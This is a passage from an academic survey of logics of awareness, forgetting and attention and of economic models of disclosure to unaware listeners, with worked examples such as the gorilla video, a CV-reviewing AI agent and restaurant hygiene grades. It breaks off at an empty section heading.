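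The logical model of the game used ordinary dynamic epistemic logic, so it assumed that the agents were fully aware of each other's vocabularies. This may be harmless for a fixed pair of ontologies, but *Multi-Agent Knowledge Evolution in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van den Berg, 2021) describes agents that also learn new terms from one another. If b has no term for lungs, a has to make b aware of the concept before they can discuss which correspondence is wrong. With partial valuations, b can add the term to its vocabulary without learning whether the whale in front of them has lungs.

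Agents who keep raising each other's awareness may end up with the same vocabulary. Van den Berg and colleagues write that their semantics "can be used to show" that public signature awareness arises in the limit of this process. Their 2020 paper offers no proof, only the intuition that if agents share all their atoms, the others will become aware of them.

In the simplest case, a fixed group of agents has n atoms between them. If someone mentions each atom publicly, everyone hears, and nobody forgets, then after n mentions every agent is aware of every atom. But these conditions rule out most of what makes a system open. Newcomers may bring in terms faster than the others can learn them, an agent may keep a term to itself because nothing prompts it to speak, and a private message makes only its recipient aware of a term. Van den Berg and colleagues leave the conditions for successful communication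 without a shared vocabulary to future research.

The experiments with the game don't fill this gap, because agents with a good alignment can communicate successfully while each keeps its own terms. A common vocabulary doesn't guarantee success either. If a and b both use the atom "fish" but a applies it only to animals with gills, they are aware of the same atom but will still misunderstand each other about whales.

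### Forgetting, and what survives it

Agents that keep acquiring terms may also need to drop some. In the semantics with partial valuations, forgetting p, written −p, deletes the truth value of p at every world. The arrows do not change, and worlds that have become indistinguishable merge. If an agent becomes aware of p and immediately forgets it, the model returns to its original state, apart from duplicate worlds that do not affect the truth of any formula.

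Between learning of p and forgetting it, however, an agent may use p to reach a conclusion. Van den Berg works through an example that starts from a single world where no atom has a value:

| Step | Worlds | What the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| +p | p; ¬p | neither p nor ¬p |
| +q | p ∧ q; p ∧ ¬q; ¬p ∧ q; ¬p ∧ ¬q | nothing about either atom |
| !p | p ∧ q; p ∧ ¬q | p |
| !(p → q) | p ∧ q | p and q |
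| −p | q | q |

The agent accepted q only because p is true and implies q, and she still accepts q after forgetting that reason. Van den Berg and colleagues suggest that a modeller can either let her keep q, which treats forgetting as a kind of abstraction, or return her to her original state, so that she loses q as well.

Van den Berg supports the first option with the alignment game. An agent may accept or reject a correspondence because of particular objects it has seen, and it can still use the improved alignment after forgetting those objects. People often do this, and an agent with little memory has little alternative.

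This kind of forgetting is more drastic than neglecting. An agent who neglects p keeps her information about it, so considering p again restores her explicit knowledge. But −p erases all her information about p. If someone mentions p again, the one remaining world splits into a p-world and a not-p-world, and she is uncertain about something she used to know.

Under Fagin and Halpern's definition, an agent who neglects evidence also keeps her conclusion, since removing p from her awareness set doesn't affect whether she explicitly knows q. Under Kubono and Tojo's definition, she may lose the conclusion along with the evidence. In their geometry example, a student who stopped being aware that two angles add up to 60 degrees would no longer explicitly know the size of angle x. Their definition fits an exam, where she must be able to give the proof, much better than it fits ordinary memory.

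Keeping a conclusion without its evidence is risky if the evidence was wrong. Suppose the original announcement of p was a mistake, and after the agent has forgotten p, someone tells her that p is false. She becomes aware of p again and discards the p-world, but she still believes q, because the model no longer connects q to p. An agent that expects corrections should therefore record which conclusions depended on p, even if she no longer uses p for anything else.

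## Attention to incoming messages

An agent can be aware of a proposition and still miss a message about it. Suppose Ann is reviewing a job application for her lab. She knows that applicants sometimes do work on diversity and could discuss it if asked, but she reads the CV for its publications and takes in nothing from the paragraph on diversity. Awareness logics can't explain why she misses it, because she has all the vocabulary she needs. Logics of attention describe which parts of a message an agent takes in.

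Att_a φ means that agent a pays attention to φ. Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl (2025), in *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)*, give each agent an attention set of formulas at each world, just as Fagin and Halpern give each agent an awareness set, and the resulting models have the same structure. Removing q from Ann's awareness set removes any explicit knowledge of q that she had, whereas removing q from her attention set leaves her beliefs unchanged and matters only when the next message about q arrives.

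A question has different effects in the two cases. When a friend asked the cook about her phone, the cook remembered that it was black. But if a colleague asks Ann about the applicant's diversity work, Ann has nothing to remember. She can truthfully say that she doesn't know and then reread the CV.

(Bledin and Rawlins, whose resistance moves draw a hearer's attention to a neglected question, use the word for something closer to awareness.)

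The logics in this section have no awareness sets, so every agent can think about every atom, and B_a φ again stands for implicit belief. In a model of both attention and awareness, an agent would have to attend to a message to get its information, and be aware of the message's atoms to use that information. Belardinelli and colleagues note that researchers have rarely discussed how attention and awareness are related.

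### Listening to everything or to nothing

The simplest model comes from van Ditmarsch, Herzig and colleagues (2013), in *Listen to Me! Public Announcements to Agents That Pay Attention — or Not*. Bolander, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2016) developed it further in *Announcements to Attentive Agents*. Each agent a has one special atom, Att_a, which is true if she is listening to everything and false if she is listening to nothing. When someone announces φ, the update makes two copies of the Kripke model, a "heard" copy that contains the actual world and an "unheard" copy:

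- in the heard copy, an agent who is listening keeps only her arrows to heard worlds where φ was true;
- in the heard copy, the arrows of an agent who isn't listening lead to the unheard copy;
- in the unheard copy, everything is as it was before the announcement.

In their example, Ann and Bill are having lunch in a cafeteria in Nancy. Bill has seen the forecast and knows whether it will snow, but Ann doesn't. Ann knows that Bill is listening, but Bill can't tell whether Ann is. Cath arrives and says that it will snow. If Ann was listening, she now believes it, though Bill doesn't know that she does. If she wasn't, she considers possible only worlds in which no announcement was heard, so she believes that Cath said nothing.

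In the event models used earlier for private messages, the event determines who receives the message. Here, who receives it depends on the world, so agents can be uncertain about who heard it. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that satisfiability is still PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary public announcements. For event models in general, it is harder (NEXPTIME-complete in the version they cite).

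A group has joint attention if everyone in it is listening and they commonly believe that everyone is. Announcing an atom p to such a group makes p common belief. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also state that announcing p produces common belief in p if and only if it is already common belief that each member is listening or believes p. The "if" half is wrong. Suppose it is common belief that Bill expects snow and isn't listening, and that Ann is listening but has no idea whether it will snow. When Cath announces that it will snow, Ann comes to believe it. But Bill thinks nothing was said, so he still believes that Ann has no idea, and it does not become common belief that it will snow.

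Speakers can also change who is listening. Clapping before an announcement gets everyone's attention, and everyone knows it. Tapping two people on the shoulder, one after the other, makes both listen but doesn't produce joint attention. The order of the taps makes a difference under the axioms of van Ditmarsch and colleagues, although they state that it doesn't. The person whom the speaker taps first is already listening when the second tap comes, and so learns that the other person is listening too, while the second person has missed the first tap.

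### Attention to some of the facts

Ann was attending to part of the CV, which a single atom Att_a can't represent. Belardinelli and Bolander (2023), in *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*, replace it with an atom Att_a p for each agent a and each ordinary atom p, meaning that a is paying attention to whether p. What agents see or hear is a "revelation", a conjunction of atoms and negated atoms that are all true. The event model contains one or more events for each part of the revelation, and two principles determine its arrows:

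- **Attentiveness:** if a is attending to p, then in every event she considers possible, the truth about p comes out and she is attending to it.
- **Inertia:** if a isn't attending to p, then no event she considers possible reveals anything about p.

Their example is a video by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in which people pass a basketball. Viewers count the passes, and about half fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Let p be "there are 15 passes" and g "a gorilla walks by". Ann watches the video with Bob, who has seen it before. She believes she will notice everything, but she attends only to p.

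Afterwards Ann believes p and has no opinion about g. She thinks the video revealed only the number of passes, so she concludes that Bob has learned nothing about a gorilla either. She is wrong about what the video showed and what Bob knows, but she has no false belief about g.

Real viewers who miss the gorilla often believe that there wasn't one, because they assume that they would have noticed it. Belardinelli and Bolander model this with default values. For each agent and atom, the modeller chooses whether an agent who isn't attending to the atom assumes that it is true, assumes that it is false, or keeps her earlier beliefs about it. A viewer who never looks at the players' feet may still assume that they are wearing shoes. If Ann's default for g is "false", she comes to believe that there was no gorilla.

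The defaults are common knowledge, so other agents can predict an inattentive agent's mistake. Belardinelli and Bolander apply this to a rescue team in which a doctor is absorbed in treating a victim when a fire breaks out. Her robot assistant works out that she believes there is no fire, so it has a reason to warn her.

Inertia is less plausible for an agent who knows that she isn't paying attention. Suppose Ann is wearing headphones at lunch and knows she can't hear the conversation. In the version of the 2013 logic where agents always know whether they are listening, she still becomes certain that Cath said nothing. A sensible person in her position would think that Cath may well have spoken. A modeller can represent this by adding events where someone reveals p or reveals ¬p, and letting Ann consider them possible as well. She would then remain uncertain about the snow, but would think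 that Bill may have heard something about it.

### Putting the conditions on the arrows

The model for attention to atoms grows very quickly with the number of agents and atoms. Each event lists some of the revealed atoms and the agents attending to each one. With n agents, an atom can be missing from the event or present with any of 2ⁿ groups attending to it, which gives 1 + 2ⁿ options per atom. A revelation of k atoms therefore needs (1 + 2ⁿ)ᵏ events, which is 25 for two agents and two atoms.

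Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl reduce the number of events by moving the information about attention from the events to the arrows. In an edge-conditioned event model, each arrow has a source condition and a target condition. Suppose agent a has an arrow from event e to event f with source condition φ and target condition ψ. After the update, she has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) if she had one from world w to world v, φ is true at w and ψ is true at v. Bolander introduced such models in 2018, with source conditions only.

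The events now need to say only which facts came out, so k atoms give 2ᵏ events, however many agents there are:

| Agents | Revealed atoms | Events in the standard model | Events in the edge-conditioned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 25 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 35,937 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,025 | 2 |

Belardinelli and colleagues prove that no cleverer standard model would avoid the growth in agents. Any standard model that has the same effect as revealing one atom p to n agents has at least 2ⁿ events. The proof goes as follows:

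1. Take any group G of agents. Build a two-world model where p is true at the actual world, exactly the members of G are attending to p, and every agent considers only the other world possible, where p is false.
2. After the revelation, the agents outside G still consider a world possible where p is false. The agents in G don't.
3. In a standard event model, the arrows between events don't depend on the world. So the event that actually occurs must have different arrows for each choice of G.
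4. There are 2ⁿ groups, so there are at least 2ⁿ events.

The edge-conditioned model for one atom has two events and three arrows per agent, and the conditions on those arrows don't get longer as agents are added. Its total size therefore grows only linearly with the number of agents, n.

This result concerns the number of agents. With each new atom, the edge-conditioned model's events still double and its arrows triple, so a CV with twenty separate facts would need about a million events, even for a single reader. Belardinelli and Bolander (2023) had already described the event models in a form that grows only linearly in both agents and atoms, but they left updating a Kripke model directly from that description to future work.

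Standard and edge-conditioned models can express the same updates, and translating a standard model into an edge-conditioned one at most triples its size. So a modeller loses little by switching to the edge-conditioned format, even for updates that don't involve attention.

### Revealing any set of formulas

Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl then extend attention from atoms to all formulas, including formulas about what other agents believe or attend to. A message reveals a finite set Γ of true formulas. The event model for Γ has these parts:

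- There is one event for each subset S of Γ, and its precondition is the conjunction of the formulas in S. The actual event is the one for the whole of Γ. The event for the empty set reveals nothing.
- For each agent a and each pair of sets T ⊆ S ⊆ Γ, there is an arrow from the event for S to the event for T.
- The source condition on this arrow is that a is attending to every formula in T and to no other formula in S.
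- The target condition is that a is attending to every formula in T.

Suppose that at the actual world, agent a is attending to exactly the formulas in T, a subset of Γ. Then only one arrow from the actual event has its source condition satisfied, and it leads to the event for T. She learns that the formulas in T were true and that she was attending to them. She also believes that T was the whole message.

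Another agent can attend to a different part of Γ and believe that *that* was the whole message. For Γ = {p, q}, the possibilities are:

| Attends to | Learns | Takes the message to be |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | p and q | p and q |
| p only | p | p |
| q only | q | q |
| neither | nothing | no message |

Since attention now applies to formulas, it can also be one-sided. In the 2023 logic, attention to the atom p meant attention to *whether* p. In the general logic, an agent's attention set may contain p but not ¬p. She then hears a message that p, but if a message that ¬p arrives, she misses it and believes that no message came.

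The choice of Γ also affects what an agent learns. An agent who attends to p but not to q learns p from the set {p, q}. If the modeller represents the same message as the single formula p ∧ q, the agent may learn nothing, because p ∧ q isn't in her attention set. The modeller therefore has to decide how to divide the message into formulas before asking which agents hear which formulas.

### Inferring inattention from a report

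Ann's lab uses an AI agent, b, to check whether reviewers neglect parts of a CV. Let p be "the applicant has published several papers in top-tier journals" and q "the applicant has made significant contributions to diversity". Both are true, and b has read the whole CV. Agent b knows that Ann hasn't read the CV yet and that she expects to take in everything, but it doesn't know what she will attend to.

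Ann then reads the CV, which reveals p and q. She attends only to p, so she believes p, has no belief about q, and thinks the CV contains nothing about diversity. The AI agent still considers four possibilities for what she attended to.

Next she fills in an online report with a box for each topic. She writes p under research and leaves the diversity box empty. Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl represent the report as the set Γ = {B_a p, ¬B_a q, ¬B_a ¬q}. The AI agent is attending to whether Ann believes p and whether she believes q, so it takes in the first two formulas:

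| Ann attended to | B_a p | B_a q | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| both topics | true | true | excluded, because she doesn't believe q |
| publications only | true | false | still possible |
| diversity only | false | true | excluded by both formulas |
| neither | false | false | excluded, because she believes p |

Only one possibility is left, so the AI agent correctly concludes that Ann paid attention to the publications and not to the diversity work.

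The model's weak step is treating the empty box as revealing that Ann has no belief about q. She might have read the paragraph and not thought it worth mentioning. If the empty box reveals nothing, then Γ is just {B_a p}, and the AI agent can't tell whether she attended to both topics or only to publications.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes a machine version of the gorilla test, in which the researchers inserted an extra object into images. OpenAI's GPT-4o reported the object in 96% of cases when asked an open question, but never when asked to count something. The model could clearly recognise the object. But the test measures what the model reports, and a system that had registered the object might leave it out because nobody had asked about it. An observer who reasons like the AI agent in Ann's lab would conclude that such a system had missed the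 object.

The example also makes bias too easy to detect. In the model, an update never changes anyone's attention set, so an agent who misses one paragraph on diversity will miss every later one that says the same thing. The AI agent can therefore identify a lasting habit from one CV. With real reviewers, it would need to compare many reports to distinguish bias from a lapse in attention.

### Principles for what agents attend to

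An attention set can contain any formulas, so an agent may attend to φ ∧ ψ and not to ψ ∧ φ. Modellers who find this too permissive can add principles. Belardinelli and colleagues discuss these:

| Principle | What it requires of a's attention set | Where it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive closure | it contains φ ∧ ψ if and only if it contains both φ and ψ | attention divided among several things |
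| Commutativity | it contains φ ∧ ψ if and only if it contains ψ ∧ φ | the order of the information doesn't matter |
| Sublanguage closure | if it contains φ, it contains every formula built from the atoms of φ | interest in a whole topic |
| Subformula closure | if it contains φ, it contains every part of φ | information that a can follow only by attending to all its parts |
| Attending to b | it contains B_b φ for every φ | following everything a speaker says |
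| Ignoring b | it contains no formula B_b φ | systematic neglect of a speaker |
| Introspection | it is the same at every world a considers possible | deliberate focus |

Most of these conditions have counterparts for awareness sets, but here they concern what an agent hears. Under subformula closure, for example, an agent who would hear a formula would also hear its subformulas if someone revealed them separately.

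The principles about particular speakers rely on treating a sincere announcement of φ by agent i as revealing B_i φ, "i believes φ". Suppose Ann listens to Bob and ignores Carol. If Bob says p, Ann learns that Bob believes p, and she will believe p herself if she trusts him on the subject. If Carol says p, Ann learns nothing and believes that Carol didn't speak. She may even conclude that Carol has no view. This differs from the silences in the earlier section on questions and answers, where the other agent actually said nothing.

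Attention to atoms can't represent this, because Bob's statement and Carol's are about the same atom. Ignoring a speaker also conflicts with sublanguage closure. If Ann attends to p, sublanguage closure requires her to attend to B_c p, "Carol believes p", because it contains no other atom, so she can't ignore Carol on that subject. Subformula closure causes a milder conflict. If Ann attends to what Bob believes about Carol's beliefs, she must also attend to Carol's beliefs. Sublanguage closure is therefore unsuitable for modelling prejudice against speakers, though it looks natural for an agent who is interested in a topic.

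Ann can also attend to what others are attending to. Att_a Att_b p means that Ann is paying attention to whether Bob is paying attention to p, in the sense that she will notice if something reveals that he is. Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl suggest using this to model social learning, where people decide what to look at by watching where others look.

### Limited capacity

None of these principles limits how much an agent can take in. An agent who attends to every formula in a message learns them all, even if there are a thousand. Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl consider an agent who can attend to at most n formulas at once. If a message contains more than n, the logic needs a priority order to determine which ones she learns. They leave this order to their next paper.

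It isn't obvious what a limit on attention should count. Belardinelli and Bolander suggested a maximum number of atoms, which works when agents attend only to atoms. Limiting the size of the attention set doesn't work for arbitrary formulas, because the set can be infinite. Under sublanguage closure, a set that contains p also contains ¬p, ¬¬p and so on. The set is also infinite if an agent attends to everything a speaker says. The limit would have to apply to the formulas an agent takes in from each message.

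Belardinelli and Rendsvig (2021) had already taken a different approach in *Epistemic Planning with Attention as a Bounded Resource*, treating attention as a limited resource that agents use up. Each agent starts with a whole number of units. When an event occurs, she asks a question about it, which is a formula that requires some number of units. If she has enough, she can distinguish events for which the answers differ. If she doesn't, she learns nothing from the question and loses her remaining units.

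In one example, an agent wants to know whether two theorems, p and q, are true. If she tries to prove p ∧ q, she runs out of attention before she learns anything. She does better to prove p and then look up the known result that p implies q, which takes less attention and gives her both theorems.

One agent's lack of attention can also affect what others learn. Another example uses the muddy children puzzle, in which each of three children can see whether the others are dirty but not whether she is. A parent says that at least one of them is dirty, and then repeatedly announces that none of them knows her own state. Normally the children work out their states from these announcements. In one variant, a child runs out of attention after the first of the repeated announcements and so doesn't learn her state from the second. In another, one child starts with no attention and another can't hear,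 and no child learns her own state, not even the one who is listening properly.

A budget also makes planning easier. In general, it is undecidable whether some sequence of actions will bring about a given state of knowledge. Belardinelli and Rendsvig show that the problem becomes decidable if every non-trivial question uses up attention and the only thing agents learn without using attention is each action's background information. The agents eventually run out of attention. After that, every action works like a public announcement of its background information, which can only remove possibilities, and a finite model has only finitely many to remove.

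In this framework, an agent who doesn't pay attention is uncertain about which event occurred, rather than believing that nothing happened. This suits the person with headphones much better than Inertia does. But the framework assumes that everyone knows what everyone else is attending to, so the AI agent in Ann's lab would have had nothing to work out. An account of a busy reviewer needs both the budget model, which covers the resources that attention uses, and the 2025 logic, which covers ignorance of other people's attention.

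### Correcting a false belief

The rescue robot has a reason to warn the doctor because she believes that there is no fire. But the warning fails. She considers only worlds without a fire possible, so telling her that there is a fire removes all of them, and with no worlds left she believes every formula. The default makes the logic fit people's mistakes better, but without it the doctor would merely have had no opinion about a fire, and the warning would have worked.

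The problem already arises in the 2013 logic, where announcements may be false. If Bill knows that it won't snow, is listening, and hears Cath say that it will, he comes to believe everything. Defaults can cause the same problem without anyone saying anything false. Suppose a viewer has heard about the gorilla and expects it, but misses it because she is absorbed in counting. If her default is that there is no gorilla, the update removes every world she considered possible.

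Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl describe this as a standard limitation of dynamic epistemic logic and suggest moving to plausibility models. These rank worlds by plausibility, and an agent believes whatever is true at the most plausible ones. A warning can then move the fire worlds to the top of the doctor's ranking without deleting any worlds.

Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, find two faults with that solution. In plausibility models, agents who believe something also believe that they believe it. This rules out an employer who sincerely professes gender equality while consistently favouring one gender in hiring, which is close to the kind of case the logic of attention is meant to uncover. Plausibility models also can't properly represent a hedged announcement, such as "your office door might be open", which should make someone give up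 the belief that the door is locked without leading her to believe anything new about it.

Their alternative works on ordinary Kripke models. If an agent believes φ, an announcement that φ might be false adds worlds where φ is false to those she considers possible. Otherwise, it changes nothing. They also extend event models to cover private and semi-private announcements of this kind. With such an operation, the robot could first say that there might be a fire, which would make the doctor uncertain, and then say that there is one. Belardinelli and Zhang also study conditions under which such an announcement fails to remove the belief, so the robot would still have to check that its first announcement had worked.

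## Disclosure to listeners who may be unaware

Most of the speakers in the earlier sections wanted their listeners to know things, but a seller with a poor product would rather the buyer didn't know how poor it is. Economists have a well-known argument that keeping quiet won't help him, because buyers will assume the worst of a seller who could prove his product's quality and doesn't. The argument holds only if buyers know what he could have proved.

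### How silence gives a restaurant away

Halpern and Piermont explain the argument with restaurant hygiene grades. Suppose inspectors give each restaurant an A, B, C, D or F, and the five grades are equally common. A patron would pay $4 extra for a meal at an A restaurant, $3 at a B, and so on down to nothing at an F. A restaurant can post its true grade in the window or leave the window empty. If all the restaurants leave their windows empty, patrons can't tell them apart and pay each one the average of $2 extra.

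This can't last, because the A restaurant would get $4 by posting its grade. Once patrons expect it to do so, an empty window means B or worse, and the average falls:

| Restaurants still silent | Extra a patron pays a silent one | Extra the best of them would get by posting |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, F | $2.00 | $4 |
| B, C, D, F | $1.50 | $3 |
| C, D, F | $1.00 | $2 |
| D, F | $0.50 | $1 |
| F | nothing | nothing |

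In every row but the last, the best silent restaurant gains by posting. Only the F restaurant has no reason to post, so an empty window means F. Economists call this unravelling, and some have concluded from it that companies will make many financial disclosures even without regulation.

The argument also requires posting to be cheap, though it need not be free. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a cost prevents unravelling only if it is large enough to offset the benefit of disclosing. If posting a grade costs 25 cents per meal, every restaurant except the F restaurant still posts. If it costs 75 cents, the D restaurant stays silent too, because it would pay more than the 50 cents it gains. Patrons must also believe that the restaurant knows its own grade. Otherwise, as Halpern and Piermont point out in *Partial Awareness* (2019), a seller might be silent because it has no information.

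Suppose a patron has never heard of the grades. The first row of the table still applies to her, but she can't reach the second row by inferring "this isn't an A restaurant" from "the window is empty". To do that, she would have to explicitly know that the restaurant has a grade and hasn't posted it, and she is unaware of the atoms in that statement. She therefore offers $2 to every restaurant that doesn't post a grade. D and F get more than they would if she knew their grades, so neither has a reason to tell her. A and B still gain by posting, if she understands what the letter means.

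*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* has a similar case, in which a firm presents its results for New York City and leaves out Boston. The question is whether investors would infer that business in Boston is worse. An investor can infer this only if she knows the firm sells there.

This kind of unawareness may not last long on a street full of restaurants. A patron who sees an A in one window can wonder why the one next door is empty, and the unravelling can then start again. This doesn't arise in Halpern and Piermont's model because it has only one seller.

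### Stand-ins for what the patron hasn't thought of

A patron may suspect that she is missing something without knowing what it is. In Halpern and Rêgo's logic with quantifiers, the worlds she considers possible can include ones whose language contains atoms she is unaware of. Halpern and Piermont add probabilities to this logic and call these extra atoms shadow propositions. A shadow proposition is true or false at a world, and its truth may be correlated with other facts, but the agent can't say what it is about.

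When someone makes her aware of new atoms, a transition rule turns her old model into a new one:

1. She discards every world that has fewer shadow propositions than there are new atoms.
2. At each remaining world, each new atom replaces a different shadow proposition and takes over its truth value. If there are several ways to match them, she may consider a separate copy of the world for each.
3. She rescales the probabilities of the remaining worlds so that they add up to 1, and divides each world's probability among its copies.

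The rule doesn't determine how to divide the probability in step 3. In one of Halpern and Piermont's examples, the agent considers only one world possible, and it contains one true shadow proposition and one false one. When she becomes aware of p, she assigns some probability α to p being the true one and 1 − α to p being the false one, so she is uncertain about what the new term refers to. In this model, a new atom inherits whatever connections its shadow proposition had, whereas the partial valuations of van den Berg and colleagues make it independent of everything the agent already knows.

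Posting a grade both introduces an atom and announces that it is true. Halpern and Piermont treat these as two updates. They apply the transition rule first, then ordinary conditioning on the atom being true.

The rule does not constrain an agent who gave zero probability to missing that many atoms. This is a serious gap, because a new idea most surprises people who were sure they had thought of everything.

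### Why a B restaurant may keep quiet

A patron who has never heard of the grades and sees a B in the restaurant's window has to guess what scale it belongs to. Halpern and Piermont show that the restaurant's decision whether to disclose its grade depends on what it expects her to guess.

In their example there are three qualities of restaurant, worth 1, 2 and 3 to the buyer, and each has its own rating. The buyer is unaware of the ratings. She gives probability 1/2 to the lowest quality and 1/4 to each of the others, so she is willing to pay 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 7/4 to a restaurant that says nothing. The middle restaurant is considering whether to post its rating:

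| How the buyer reads the middle rating | Her beliefs afterwards | What she will pay |
|---|---|---|
| as the middle of three ratings | certainly the middle quality | 2 |
| as the lower of two ratings | 2/3 lowest, 1/3 middle | 4/3 |
| she doesn't see it | unchanged | 7/4 |

A middle-quality restaurant gains by posting its rating if the customer understands it. But if she thinks there are only two ratings, she groups middle quality with the lowest, and the restaurant would have done better not to post it. The best restaurant posts its rating in either case, and the worst has no reason to.

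Halpern and Piermont say that the middle restaurant will post its rating when it is sufficiently confident that the buyer will read it correctly. The threshold follows from their numbers. Let r be the probability that she reads the rating correctly, and suppose that the price doesn't influence her beliefs. The restaurant sets its price before it finds out how she reads the rating. It can charge 2 and lose the sale if she misreads the rating, which earns 2r on average, or charge 4/3 and always make the sale. Staying silent earns 7/4, so the restaurant should post only if r is above 7/8.

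Their informal example of the problem is a B restaurant whose patrons think the grades are pass-fail. Disclosing the grade hurts the restaurant only if patrons count a B as a fail. With the five equally common grades above, a patron who takes B to mean "anything but an A" pays $1.50, less than the $2 she pays a silent restaurant. If she takes it to mean "passed", with D as the lowest passing grade, she pays $2.50.

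The weakest assumption in Halpern and Piermont's model is that a buyer who sees no rating keeps her old beliefs. This is right for a buyer who suspects nothing. But the buyer in the example considers worlds that contain shadow ratings, and she understands that the seller knows which of them is true. She could therefore reason, as used-car buyers often do, that he knows something she has never heard of and isn't telling her. A buyer who reasons this way would pay less than 7/4 to a restaurant that discloses no rating, and some of the unravelling would return.

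### How a mention changes beliefs about other things

In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a stricter rule for growing awareness, called reverse Bayesianism. Roughly, if an agent is already aware of ψ and ψ′, becoming aware of φ shouldn't change how likely she thinks ψ is relative to ψ′. Halpern and Piermont object that the mere existence of φ may be informative. In their example, a woman sees a man do something questionable and decides that he isn't rational. When she later becomes aware of a fact she had never considered, she admits that she didn't fully understand the situation and thinks it more likely that he had reasons for what he did.

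Suppose, for example, that a woman watches her neighbour walk past a good, cheap restaurant every evening to eat at an expensive one. She is fairly sure that she has considered everything relevant and that he is being foolish. Then someone mentions that restaurants have hygiene grades:

| Is she missing something? | Does he have a good reason? | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
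| yes | yes | 15% | 75% |
| yes | no | 5% | 25% |
| no | no | 80% | 0% |

The mention rules out the last row, and the transition rule rescales the other two. The odds that he has a good reason rise from 15:85 to 75:25, although nobody has told her either restaurant's grade. Reverse Bayesianism would keep them at 15:85.

In the extreme case, mentioning one atom can settle whether another is true. Halpern and Piermont describe an agent who considers two worlds possible, one with a shadow proposition and one without. If p is true at the first, then becoming aware of a new atom p′ teaches her p, because only the first world has a shadow proposition that could stand for p′. This resembles the earlier disclosure problem, in which mentioning an atom revealed whether that same atom was true. But here the inference is reasonable, since she already believed that p would be true if she was missing something.

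Reverse Bayesianism still holds for matters unconnected with what the woman was missing. Hearing about hygiene grades shouldn't change the odds she gives to rain tomorrow, and under the transition rule it doesn't, as long as she thought rain was equally likely in the worlds where she was missing something and the worlds where she wasn't. The transition rule covers both kinds of case, but it predicts less, because the relative likelihood of two familiar propositions can change in any way, depending on the probabilities the modeller gives to the shadow worlds.

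The version for several agents is also limited by Halpern and Piermont's assumption that nobody else notices when an agent becomes aware of something. After a patron reads the grade a restaurant has posted, the restaurant still believes that she has never heard of grades. This doesn't affect the example above, where the restaurant decides beforehand, but it would matter in a longer exchange.

### What experiments on disclosure can separate

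Unravelling often fails in the laboratory too. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a simple game in which a sender has private information and can disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Their stated expectations of what receivers would do were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least until they had repeated feedback. Withholding unfavourable information was therefore not much of a mistake, because many receivers didn't assume the worst.

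Other economists put more of the blame on senders. In the restaurant table, the A restaurant needs hardly any strategic reasoning to see that it should post. The D restaurant may post only after working out that A, B and C will all post. Level-k models describe people who can follow such reasoning only for a limited number of steps, k.

Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, tested this explanation by making the reasoning easier in two ways. Their four treatments combined simultaneous or essentially sequential decisions with a high or low cost of disclosure. Sequential decisions and a low cost each increased disclosure, and together they led to virtually full disclosure. A calibrated level-k model also predicted how often particular players would disclose.

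Neither experiment was designed to test unawareness. The players know that there is something to disclose, so unawareness can't explain why they fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. Unravelling can therefore fail even among fully aware people. If customers queue outside a restaurant that doesn't display its hygiene grade, that doesn't show that they have never heard of hygiene grades.

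Halpern and Piermont suggest that unawareness may play a part even here, because participants may not think of actions an opponent could have taken but didn't. This would be inattention to an option that the rules had already mentioned, which is hard to distinguish from poor reasoning. For instance, making decisions in sequence shortens the reasoning a sender needs, but it might also remind her that disclosure is an option.

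Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, designed an experiment that varies awareness directly. According to their *Online Appendix* (2025), participants first play 15 rounds in which a seller's product has quality 2 or 3. In round 16 the product also has a feature, *a* or *b*. Feature *a* makes a product of quality 3 better and one of quality 2 worse. In treatment A, both players learn about the feature before the seller sends a message. In treatment U, only the seller does, and the buyer finds out before buying only if the seller mentions it. In the Chinese sessions, these were the buyer's payoffs in yuan:

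| Units bought | 2 with *a* | 2 with *b* | 3 with *b* | 3 with *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 24 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 36 | 28 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 24 | 40 |

A fully informed buyer buys one unit in the first column, two in the second, three in the third and four in the last. Sellers want to sell more units. Their messages can be vague but have to include the truth.

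The payoffs produce unravelling in treatment A. Suppose the four combinations are equally likely. If the message is completely vague, the buyer does best to buy two units, for an average payoff of 23.5. A seller with the best product proves what it is because he can then sell four, and a seller with the next best proves his and sells three. The buyer then takes a vague message to mean quality 2, where one unit and two units both give an average payoff of 24. A seller with feature *b* therefore proves it to be sure of selling two, and a seller who still says nothing about the feature must have *a*.

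In treatment U, a seller whose product has quality 2 and feature *a* can report only "2", and the buyer then has no reason to wonder about the feature. The seller can instead mention all four combinations, which makes the buyer aware of the feature without telling her anything about this product.

The theory predicts unravelling in treatment A but not in treatment U, and the overall results were consistent with this. On closer inspection, however, Li and Schipper found that buyers' confusion was driving the result. Some sellers naively made buyers aware of the feature, and the buyers then didn't know how to interpret it, whereas in the theory information stays hidden because the seller keeps quiet and the buyer suspects nothing.

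The screens may have contributed to the confusion. In treatment A, buyers saw the payoff table before the message, along with a reminder that any statement about the feature had to be true. In treatment U, newly aware buyers saw the table and the message together, without the reminder. The experiment's design separates unawareness from uncertainty, but the results don't yet confirm that sellers exploit unawareness as the theory describes. They do suggest that listeners need some explanation of a new concept before they can use it.

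### Games in which speakers choose what to mention

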